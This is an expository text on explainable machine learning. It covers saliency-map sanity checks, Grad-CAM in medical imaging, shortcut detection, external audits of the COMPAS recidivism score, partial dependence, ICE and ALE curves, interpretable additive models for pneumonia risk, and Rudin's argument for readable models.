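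Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that pure noise gets an excellent score on these checks, because two noisy heatmaps don't resemble each other. They also argue that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whatever the top layers do. When the researchers blurred parts of pictures and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop identified the important parts much better than gradients or Integrated Gradients did.

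Given these replies, it seems wrong to rank methods by the sanity checks or to reject one for failing on a single task. The comparison with edge detectors and the warning against judging a heatmap by its looks still stand. The checks also remain in use. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies weight randomisation to a newer type of image network.

### Heatmaps in medical imaging

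Doctors can check whether a heatmap highlights the disease they see in a scan. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist with five years of experience rated 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps of three-dimensional scans, 50 from each of three datasets. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

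*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much better result. Three radiologists read 912 images, first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time. But they always saw the heatmaps on the second reading, so, as with the huskies, familiarity with the images may explain part of the gain. The heatmaps were fairly precise, with the highest point inside the marked lesion in 91% of cases. The two studies used different networks and different scans, so Grad-CAM's performance on one system is a poor predictor of its performance on another.

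A heatmap that highlights the wrong area is also hard to interpret, because the network may have used something other than the lesion, or the heatmap may misrepresent what the network used. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps for correctly classified chest X-rays and found that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, but 9% highlighted visible artefacts. In those 9%, the network may have used a shortcut to reach the correct classification, or the heatmap may be poor. The only way to find out is to test the network, for example by removing the artefacts.

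### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The students in the husky experiment saw snow in several of the pictures and knew enough about machine learning to be suspicious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested a harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a model as relying on this signal if adding it to pictures of other classes changed over 85% of the predictions to that class, and as normal if it changed fewer than 10%.

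They compared heatmaps with a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and usually far below 0.1 for random ones. These are the results for plain gradients and the hospital tag:

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged picture, model that uses the tag: heatmap against the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Tagged picture, normal model: heatmap against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
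| Untagged picture: heatmaps of the two models against each other | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the model ignored it, and even more on the dog pictures. Someone who suspected the tag could therefore easily have rejected a good model. On untagged pictures, the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar, so they showed some sign of the difference between the models. A hospital would find this hard to use because it normally has one model and no clean copy to compare it with.

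The same work tested a concept-based method, TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. The user supplies pictures that show the concept, and the software finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates them from other pictures. It then calculates how often a small step in that direction would raise the class's score. TCAV gives a score for a named concept, whereas a heatmap shows only a location, but users have to think of the concept first.

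In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The median ratings for a classifier that did rely on one were:

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
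| Concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure that works for all types of explanation.

Newer results suggest that whether a heatmap reveals a shortcut depends on the shortcut. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a classifier learned to recognise cars by a white square in the corner. Even on pictures without the square, Grad-CAM's highest point was in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a gradient heatmap. A viewer who knew nothing about the square would probably wonder why an empty corner mattered. But *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*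 (2025) points out that shortcuts often move from picture to picture and may be rare. It divides pictures into meaningful regions and summarises in a table how much each kind of region contributed across many heatmaps. For the wolves, "snow" might top such a table. SpRAy, described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), instead clusters large numbers of heatmaps, so that an unusual strategy can show up as a group. Both methods save experts from looking through every heatmap.

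Other researchers have tried to find concepts without asking the user for them. The method in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for concepts that influence a class but rarely occur with it in unbiased data. It found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both already known from earlier work. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) also needs no labels for the shortcut, and suppressing the concepts it found substantially improved accuracy on the worst-affected groups in two standard datasets. Researchers already knew the shortcuts in those datasets, so these tests measure how well the method rediscovers known shortcuts. *BlueGlass* (2025) is closer to a search for unknown ones. It split an object detector's internal values into thousands of simpler units, and people looked at the 64 image regions that activated a unit most. One unit responded strongly to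 hands, which the researchers considered a likely shortcut.

Concept-based explanations can also be wrong about the network. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block to a varying share of the training pictures, from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the classifier needed the real content less, so the weights that an explanation gives to real concepts should have shrunk. For one common method, a post-hoc concept bottleneck, they rose sharply on a dataset of faces when every training picture had the block. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people to mark irrelevant concepts in a model of this type, but the researchers had first added some likely shortcuts to its list of concepts. The explanation could not have shown a shortcut that was missing from the list.

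Some shortcuts are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. If a diagnostic model used that information, a heatmap might correctly highlight the pixels involved, but a radiologist would still see nothing wrong with them.

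## Inspecting the COMPAS recidivism score from outside

COMPAS is a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company Northpointe, now called equivant, sells the software and keeps its calculations secret. Outsiders who wanted to examine COMPAS had only a fixed list of people with their scores, whereas the researchers who tested heatmaps could run their networks on any picture and even retrain them. The outsiders also didn't know exactly which facts about each person the software had used. Guidotti and colleagues address neither difficulty in their survey.

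### Error rates in Broward County

The best-known outside analysis is ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). Reporters at the news organisation used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 pretrial cases, because the county mainly uses COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. They then matched these people to public criminal records by name and date of birth. About 4% of the matches in a random sample of 400 were wrong.

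COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk", and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It had two years of data for 7,214 people. These are the results for the two largest groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
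| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Scored higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The third row gives the false positive rates, and the fourth gives the false negative rates. Northpointe objected to combining medium and high scores. But when ProPublica counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rates were 16% and 5%, so the ratio was even larger.

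equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the conclusion of racial bias and defends the score on the basis of "predictive parity". This is a form of calibration: a higher-risk label should mean the same chance of reoffending whatever the person's race. The last row of the table shows that COMPAS came close to this. The two sides' measures are linked by simple arithmetic. If $p$ is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of its higher-risk members who reoffend, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, then

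$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

If COMPAS had the same PPV (63%) and false negative rate (28%) for white defendants as for black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would still be only about 27%, compared with 45% for black defendants, because a smaller share of white defendants reoffended. An imperfect score therefore can't equalise all these measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. The reoffending rates are also uncertain, because an arrest is only a rough sign of a crime and police may arrest some groups more readily than others.

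ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* argues that COMPAS works differently for the two groups even after allowing for this. It cites likelihood ratios of 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants, which measure how much a higher-risk label raises the odds of reoffending. It then concludes that white defendants with higher scores are more likely to reoffend than black defendants with higher scores. But ProPublica's own table shows that 59% of these white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of the black defendants. The rate was lower for white defendants, despite their larger ratio, because they started from lower odds.

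Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by assessment date and found an important error in the two-year datasets, which many other researchers have used. If a dataset contains too many or too few reoffenders, the shares in the second and last rows will be wrong. The false positive and false negative rates are less vulnerable because each is computed within a single outcome group.

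To investigate how COMPAS arrives at its scores, which unequal error rates don't show, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants. The regression, a surrogate for COMPAS, used race, sex, age, prior crimes, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended to predict who would get a higher-risk score. ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than comparable white defendants. The percentage applies to a reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior crimes and no later offence. The published coefficients give him about an 18% probability of a higher score if he is white and 26% if he is black. These figures show how COMPAS itself treats such men only to the extent that the regression describes COMPAS accurately.

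### Curves that need a queryable model

An auditor who could run COMPAS would have better tools, such as sensitivity analysis, which changes an input and measures how much the output changes. If a risk score rises from 3 to 7 as the number of prior arrests goes from 0 to 10, with everything else fixed, the range is 4. The range may be different for someone of another age, so the auditor needs a way to combine many people's results.

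Partial dependence, which Friedman introduced in 2001, takes the average. Let $x_S$ be the feature of interest and $x_{C,i}$ the other features of person $i$. The curve is

$$\hat f_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_S, x_{C,i}).$$

To find the curve's height at five prior arrests, the software sets everyone's prior arrests to five, leaves their other features unchanged, runs the model on all $N$ altered records and averages the outputs.

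The average can hide a strong effect. Suppose a risk score rises with a feature $x_1$ for half of the defendants and falls by the same amount for the other half:

| $x_1$ | Score, first half | Score, second half | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

The partial dependence curve is flat, so a reader would conclude that $x_1$ doesn't matter, although it moves every defendant's score by four points. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, therefore draw a separate curve for each person, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Here half of the curves would slope up and half down. The partial dependence curve is the average of all the ICE curves.

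In 1,000 simulated records, one feature had a slope of −5 or +5, depending on the sign of another feature. A boosted tree model learned the pattern, but its partial dependence plot was nearly flat. In real data on Boston house prices, the average curve for the age of the homes was also nearly flat, even though predicted prices rose with age in districts where homes had many rooms and fell in the others.

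ICE curves that start at different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift them to a common starting point. If the curves then coincide, the feature has the same effect on everyone's prediction. Northpointe's published formula for COMPAS is a sum of separate terms. If it is correct, everyone's curve for age should have the same shape, and averaging the curves into a partial dependence plot would hide no differences in the effect of age.

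### Correlated features

Averaging causes a second problem when features are correlated. To draw the curve for prior arrests, partial dependence sets the count to values such as twenty for everyone in the data, including 18-year-olds, and the model's output for such unlikely people may be almost arbitrary. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, shows this with two features that are nearly equal in every record, where the true outcome is $x_1 + x_2^2$. He fitted a tree to 200 such records. For small values of $x_1$, the partial dependence curve was much too high because it relied on pairing a small $x_1$ with a large $x_2$, which never happens in the data.

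A marginal plot instead averages the output only over people who have a given value of $x_1$. This avoids impossible combinations of features but mixes the effects of the two features. Between $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_1 = 0.6$, the first feature adds 0.2 to the outcome, but the marginal plot rises by about 0.4 because $x_2$ also rises and adds roughly another 0.2.

Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), has four steps:

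1. It divides the range of the feature into intervals with about the same number of people in each.
2. It runs the model twice for each person, with the feature set to the lower and then the upper end of that person's interval and the other features unchanged.
3. It averages the differences within each interval.
4. It adds up these averages from left to right and shifts the curve so that its mean is zero.

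Before the shift, the curve is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n(k)} \sum_{i \in N(k)} \bigl[f(z_k, x_{C,i}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{C,i})\bigr],$$

where $N(k)$ is the set of $n(k)$ people between $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$, and $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$. In Apley's example, each person's $x_2^2$ appears in both runs and cancels out, which leaves exactly the contribution of $x_1$. People also stay close to their real values, so the model rarely has to deal with impossible cases.

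ALE needs two runs per person regardless of the number of intervals, whereas partial dependence needs one run per person for every point on the curve. For 7,214 defendants and 50 points, that is about 14,000 runs instead of 361,000. But ALE also averages across people, so if the two halves in the table above had similar values of $x_1$, the ALE curve would be just as flat. Apley warns against interpreting a single feature's curve on its own when features interact strongly.

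The same problem affects attempts to rank features by a single number. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that rankings that ignore correlations between features often differ drastically from rankings that account for them, as the two versions of SHAP can, and that both kinds have serious shortcomings. An auditor who reported only one such ranking for a risk score could therefore unknowingly mislead a court.

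### Obscuring a feature

Race doesn't appear in the published COMPAS formula, so changing a defendant's recorded race would presumably leave the score the same. Race could still affect the score through other features. The classic example is redlining, where lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcodes strongly linked to it. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) measures this kind of effect by altering the data until race can't be predicted from the remaining features, then checking how much accuracy the model loses.

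They alter each feature separately. Suppose the median number of prior arrests is 2 in one group and 6 in the other. The method gives the middle person in each group the value 4, and does the same at every other rank. Both groups then have the same distribution, but people keep their order within their own group, so most of the useful information survives. If $X$ is the original data, $X \setminus X_i$ the data with feature $i$ obscured, and $Y$ the true outcomes, the indirect influence of the feature is

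$$\text{influence}(i) = \text{accuracy}(f, X, Y) - \text{accuracy}(f, X \setminus X_i, Y).$$

The method runs the model on the altered records without retraining it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that, because the method treats features one at a time, it may miss information about race that lies in a combination of them. The definition of influence is also limited, because the measured influence would be zero if a model's use of race moved errors from one group to the other without changing their total number.

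Of these methods, only the marginal plot works on a fixed list of scores, because the others need the model's output for people who aren't on the list. An outsider can compute the average COMPAS score at each age, but that average also includes the effect of everything else that changes with age. An outsider could also fit a surrogate to the scores and plot its curves, but the curves would describe the surrogate rather than COMPAS.

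### Reconstructing the effect of age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, isolated one part of COMPAS without querying it. They started from the formula in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which defines the violent recidivism score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and three subscales (history of violence, history of noncompliance, and education and work). Only the two ages can lower the score.

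People who were first arrested at their current age and have the lowest value on every subscale should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the data contain at least one such person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the effect of age alone. Most of the questionnaire answers are missing from the data, but they add nothing to the scores of people at the edge. An ordinary regression could wrongly attribute to age the effects of missing answers that are correlated with it.

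The edge was clearly curved, not straight as the guide implies. The raw general recidivism score, which the software converts to the score of 1 to 10, fell by about 0.056 points for each year of age up to 33, by 0.033 from 33 to 50 and by 0.021 after that. The violent score fell much faster among the youngest defendants, by 0.205 a year up to about 22.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the effect of age and tried to predict the rest of each score, but criminal history helped surprisingly little. Adding race reduced the typical error of their best model for the general score only from 0.521 to 0.506. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

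They also repeated ProPublica's regression and again found a large coefficient for race, but they interpreted it differently. ProPublica sorted people into three broad age bands, which poorly approximate a curve that is steepest among the young. Since race and age are correlated in these data, the coefficient for race may include part of the effect of age. A model that used only age would be as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

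The curved edge is the strongest of these findings because a computer program should produce scores without random noise, and the edge was smooth, with fewer than ten outliers for each score. It still rests on assumptions that the researchers could only partly check. They had all four items of the criminal involvement subscale and eight of the nine for history of violence, but none of the twelve on education and work or the ten on substance abuse.

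The result on race is weaker, because a small drop in average error can correspond to a noticeable difference between groups. If two groups of equal size differed by a constant amount, and nothing else in the data revealed race, a drop from 0.521 to 0.506 would mean a gap of about 0.25 raw points. A young defendant's score takes more than four years to fall that far. Such a gap could come entirely from the missing questions on work, education and drugs, which Rudin and colleagues expect to be highly correlated with race. Their analysis therefore shows that ProPublica's regression doesn't prove that COMPAS uses race or a substitute for it, but the analysis doesn't rule out that COMPAS does so.

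### Northpointe's objections

Two Northpointe employees, Jackson and Mendoza, replied that the equation in the guide was an informal description and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) take this as a sign that the company may transform age, as they had conjectured. That seems reasonable, although the company did not release the transformation.

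Jackson and Mendoza also criticised a test in which models predicted the remaining score about equally well with and without age. Both versions included age at first arrest, which can partly stand in for age. The criticism is fair, and Rudin and colleagues answered only that they had found no separate effect of age at first arrest.

Northpointe also objected that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the lower edge for criminal history became somewhat clearer, and they accepted that cleaner data might reveal how COMPAS uses criminal history. Their original finding that criminal history matters little is therefore the least secure of the three.

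ProPublica and equivant disagree on the number of inputs. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the core scores come from 137 questions. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that the risk assessment has "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 items assess defendants' needs. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questionnaire items used in the violent score. These figures may be compatible if equivant counts a whole subscale as one input, but an outsider can't check this.

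### What the records can settle

Scores and outcomes are enough to measure error rates and calibration. Data errors aside, publishing Northpointe's formula would not change the false positive rates ProPublica calculated. Records can also contradict a published description, as the curved edge did.

Outside analyses of COMPAS scores can't show how one defendant's score would change if a single answer changed. Many formulas can fit the same list of scores, and some may use race or its substitutes much more than others. Rudin and colleagues mention an analysis by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) that addresses this problem by looking at all models that approximate COMPAS well and finding those that depend on race the most and the least. This gives a range for how much COMPAS might depend on race, but it covers only models built from features the researchers have.

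Query access would settle some of these questions quickly. An auditor could submit the same questionnaire twice, changing only the answer about employment, and compare the scores. The language model that copied medical prediction models had this kind of access. With a complete list of inputs and everyone's answers, an auditor could also test a proposed formula. Because COMPAS has no random component, the right formula should reproduce every score exactly, and any mismatch would point to a wrong formula or a data error.

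Without the formula or the answers entered into it, outsiders can't explain even suspicious scores. One person in the Broward data had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, and received the lowest possible score for violence. Someone may have mistyped an answer, or the formula may give such a history little weight. Northpointe says that agencies using COMPAS have full access to its variables and scoring rules, so they could presumably check, but defendants can't. In Wisconsin, the report containing a defendant's score describes the method only as proprietary. Rudin and colleagues argue that courts don't need such a score, since short lists of readable rules predict reoffending about as accurately.

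## A pneumonia risk model built to be readable

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained neural networks to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Unlike the outsiders who studied COMPAS, the researchers had built the networks themselves and could query them at will. They still decided the networks were too risky to use on patients, and chose logistic regression instead.

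*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the models in a pneumonia project, which learned if-then rules, produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without it they would have been at much higher risk, so a hospital that relied on the rule might have sent home the patients who most needed treatment.

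The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to fix it, such as training without asthmatics, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, and a network might then have rated them as low risk. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it.

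This caution reduced accuracy. The study measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5. On one dataset the networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, and on another, the difference was about 0.02.

### Curves that add up

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a generalized additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M. In the Pisa survey's classification this is transparent design. The model has the form

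$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and the second sum covers only some pairs of features. The link function $g$ turns a probability $p$ into log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Each shape function $f_j$ is a curve that gives the number of points for every value of one feature. Each $f_{ij}$ gives the points for a combination of two features, and one can draw it as a heatmap. Logistic regression is the special case in which all the curves are straight lines and there are no pairs.

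A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a score of −2.2. In the pneumonia model, the curve for age adds about 0.35 points for patients over 85 and subtracts about 0.25 for those under 50. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. If all other terms are zero, the risks are:

| Patient | Baseline | Age | Fever | Score | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 88, high fever | −2.2 | +0.35 | +1 | −0.85 | 30% |
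| Aged 40, high fever | −2.2 | −0.25 | +1 | −1.45 | 19% |
| Aged 40, no fever | −2.2 | −0.25 | 0 | −2.45 | 8% |

The pairs capture effects that separate curves can't. For example, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest, probably because childhood cancers differ from those of old age.

Boosting builds the curves in small steps:

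1. It starts with flat curves, so that every patient gets the same prediction.
2. It calculates how far each prediction is from the patient's actual outcome.
3. It fits a small decision tree to these errors using only one feature, and adds a fraction of the result to that feature's curve.
4. It repeats the last two steps many times with different features.
5. It ranks all pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining errors and adds the best ones. Cross-validation, which tests the model on patients held back from training, determines how many to include.

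Ordinary boosted trees can use many features in one tree, which makes their effects hard to separate. In this model, each feature's trees change only that feature's curve, so a reader can still plot the curve however many trees there are. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results, and used the variation between resamples to give each curve error bars. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, cites earlier work in which small trees of this kind generally performed better than other ways of fitting the curves.

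The dataset held 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and 10.9% of them had died. The model learned from 9,847 patients and made predictions for the other 4,352. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients of a large hospital would return within 30 days, with 195,901 patients for training and 3,956 features. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
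| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosted ensemble) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable additive model did best on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. Its lead over logistic regression on pneumonia is partly due to the data logistic regression received, in which doctors had divided ages and test results into ranges, such as 55 to 63 years. When the additive model was given the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which would remove most of its lead. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a later talk, the additive model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks on these data.

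### Repairing one term

The new model also learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, but the pattern was visible in a separate graph. Someone editing the model can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk score. Because the software shifts every term to average zero over the training patients, deleting one doesn't change their average score.

The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, get more care and get it earlier. The researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern, so they were right to worry about problems they hadn't found.

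Test data can't confirm that a repair is correct. The asthmatics in the test set had received intensive care too, so a model that rates them as high risk would probably have a slightly lower AUC than the uncorrected one. The repair depends on doctors knowing why these patients survived. A higher AUC on hospital records may therefore partly reflect how well a model has learned the effects of hospital treatment.

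It is less clear how much of such a model a doctor could take in. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and one for each of 10 pairs of features, out of 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues would show doctors all the terms of a model this size, but they didn't test whether doctors could follow them. In the experiments with apartment prices, people couldn't predict the model's output well even with only eight visible weights.

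The readmission model has 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read in full, but the software can sort them by how many points each adds for a given patient. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk of returning, the four largest terms were all counts of earlier hospital stays. So although the model contains no hidden steps, people can read it mainly through local explanations.

### Rule lists, decision sets and prototypes

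Other transparent designs use rules. One example is the Bayesian rule list, the type of model used for the stroke predictor in the Pisa survey. The algorithm gives every possible list of if-then rules a prior probability, which is higher for short lists with short rules. It then searches for a list that is probable given both this prior and how well the list fits the data.

CORELS instead finds the best possible list, by minimising

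$$\frac{\text{misclassified training records}}{\text{all training records}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Checking every list would take far too long, but mathematical bounds allow CORELS to discard most of them unseen. On the Broward County data it finished in under a minute, and Rudin gives the result:

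- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

She reports that this list has similar error rates to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. That result reflects the weakness of COMPAS as much as the strength of rule lists, because ProPublica's figures imply that COMPAS is right about only two in three defendants. The list also gives a judge less information than a score from 1 to 10. But it is easy to criticise, since anyone can see that it uses only age and sex to predict the arrest of a 19-year-old man with no record.

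The rules in a decision set have no order, so a reader can interpret each one separately. Training penalises long rules, large sets and overlapping rules, and reducing overlap makes conflicts between rules rarer. A record that matches no rule gets a default label.

Rules don't work on pixels, so some image networks use prototypes instead. These are parts of training pictures that the network picks out during training as typical of a class, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network classifies a new picture by comparing its parts with the prototypes and adding up the weighted similarities, so the explanation is part of the calculation. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. However, a viewer can see only that the network treats two patches as similar, not whether the reason is colour, texture or shape. The layers that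 compute the similarity are as hard to understand as those in the original networks.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on readable models instead of black boxes with explanations. She objects to judging surrogates by fidelity, and her other arguments are more practical.

People who use a risk score often know things that aren't in the data. A judge who knows the details of a crime can't combine them well with the score without knowing whether it already accounts for the seriousness of the charge. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't account for it, and many judges may not know this.

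Long questionnaires also lead to more mistakes. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one. This is an argument for models with few inputs, and it applies equally to a black box with five inputs. Readability helps separately, because someone who can follow the calculation has a chance of noticing that a result makes no sense.

Explanations can also be too incomplete to help. Rudin shows two heatmaps for the same picture, one of the evidence that it contains a Siberian husky and one of the evidence that it contains a transverse flute, and they look almost the same. And when a black box with an explanation goes wrong, its owner has to troubleshoot both the black box and the model that explains it.

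Her evidence that readable models can be equally accurate comes partly from her work on failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Understanding the results allowed her team to correct errors in the data and build better features, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. Benchmarks with fixed datasets don't measure this advantage.

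Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. A finite dataset usually can't single out one best model, so many models may be nearly as accurate as the best. She calls these the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a readable model. She presents this as a theory about why such models often exist, so a lender or hospital would still have to look for one in its own data. But if many readable models fit equally well, they may give different reasons for the same decision, and the reasons a patient hears may depend on which model happened to be chosen.

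Rudin suggests two policies regulators could adopt. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She expects companies to resist because a secret formula is easier to sell than a list of three rules.

### Objections

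Rudin's argument is weakest for images and text. Prototypes make only part of an image network readable, and many newer models have no known readable design. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that no readable design is known for large language models and that post hoc methods are often the only tools available for such systems. Rudin co-wrote the paper, so she accepts this limit. She and her co-authors still prefer readable models wherever they are feasible.

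Readable models can also take considerable time and skill to design. Rudin describes a doctor who spent months trying to build a points table by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the weights. Specialised software can now find the best table within minutes if the number of variables is moderate. But people must still decide what "readable" means for the task and choose meaningful features, and many organisations have no staff trained to do this. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods designed to produce the smallest models take significantly longer to train. Rudin argues that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. This argument is convincing for decisions about medical care or prison, but less so for minor ones.

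The third objection concerns models that everyone agrees are readable. Suppose two conditions, A and B, nearly always occur together, and patients with both need one extra point. These two models then give almost every patient the same score:

| | Points for A | Points for B | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | 0 |

In the second model, B appears to protect patients. The graph shows exactly how the model calculates the score, but a doctor would be wrong to take it as a fact about the disease. Deleting B's term wouldn't help, because patients with both conditions would then get 1.5 points instead of 1. In the readmission model, a patient's hospital stays in the last three months also count towards the totals for six months, twelve months and life. The model probably divides the points among these four terms somewhat arbitrarily.

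Caruana and colleagues warn that their models are based on correlations, and that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the graphs of other features. This complicates the asthma repair, because if someone removed the asthma feature and retrained the model, related features such as chronic lung disease or wheezing could take over part of its effect.

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured how much related features limit an edit. They trained an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a current version of the pneumonia model, to identify survey respondents who had had a heart attack. With a single threshold for everyone, it detected 89% of the men's heart attacks but only 75% of the women's. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the average gap from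 13 percentage points to 4. The rest presumably came from other features that differ between men and women. Also adjusting the baseline score for each sex reduced the gap to 1 point. But using separate thresholds for men and women worked equally well, and it also worked for XGBoost, so this repair didn't require a readable model. The EBM's advantage was showing where sex entered the predictions, for example in combination with age and smoking.

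### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

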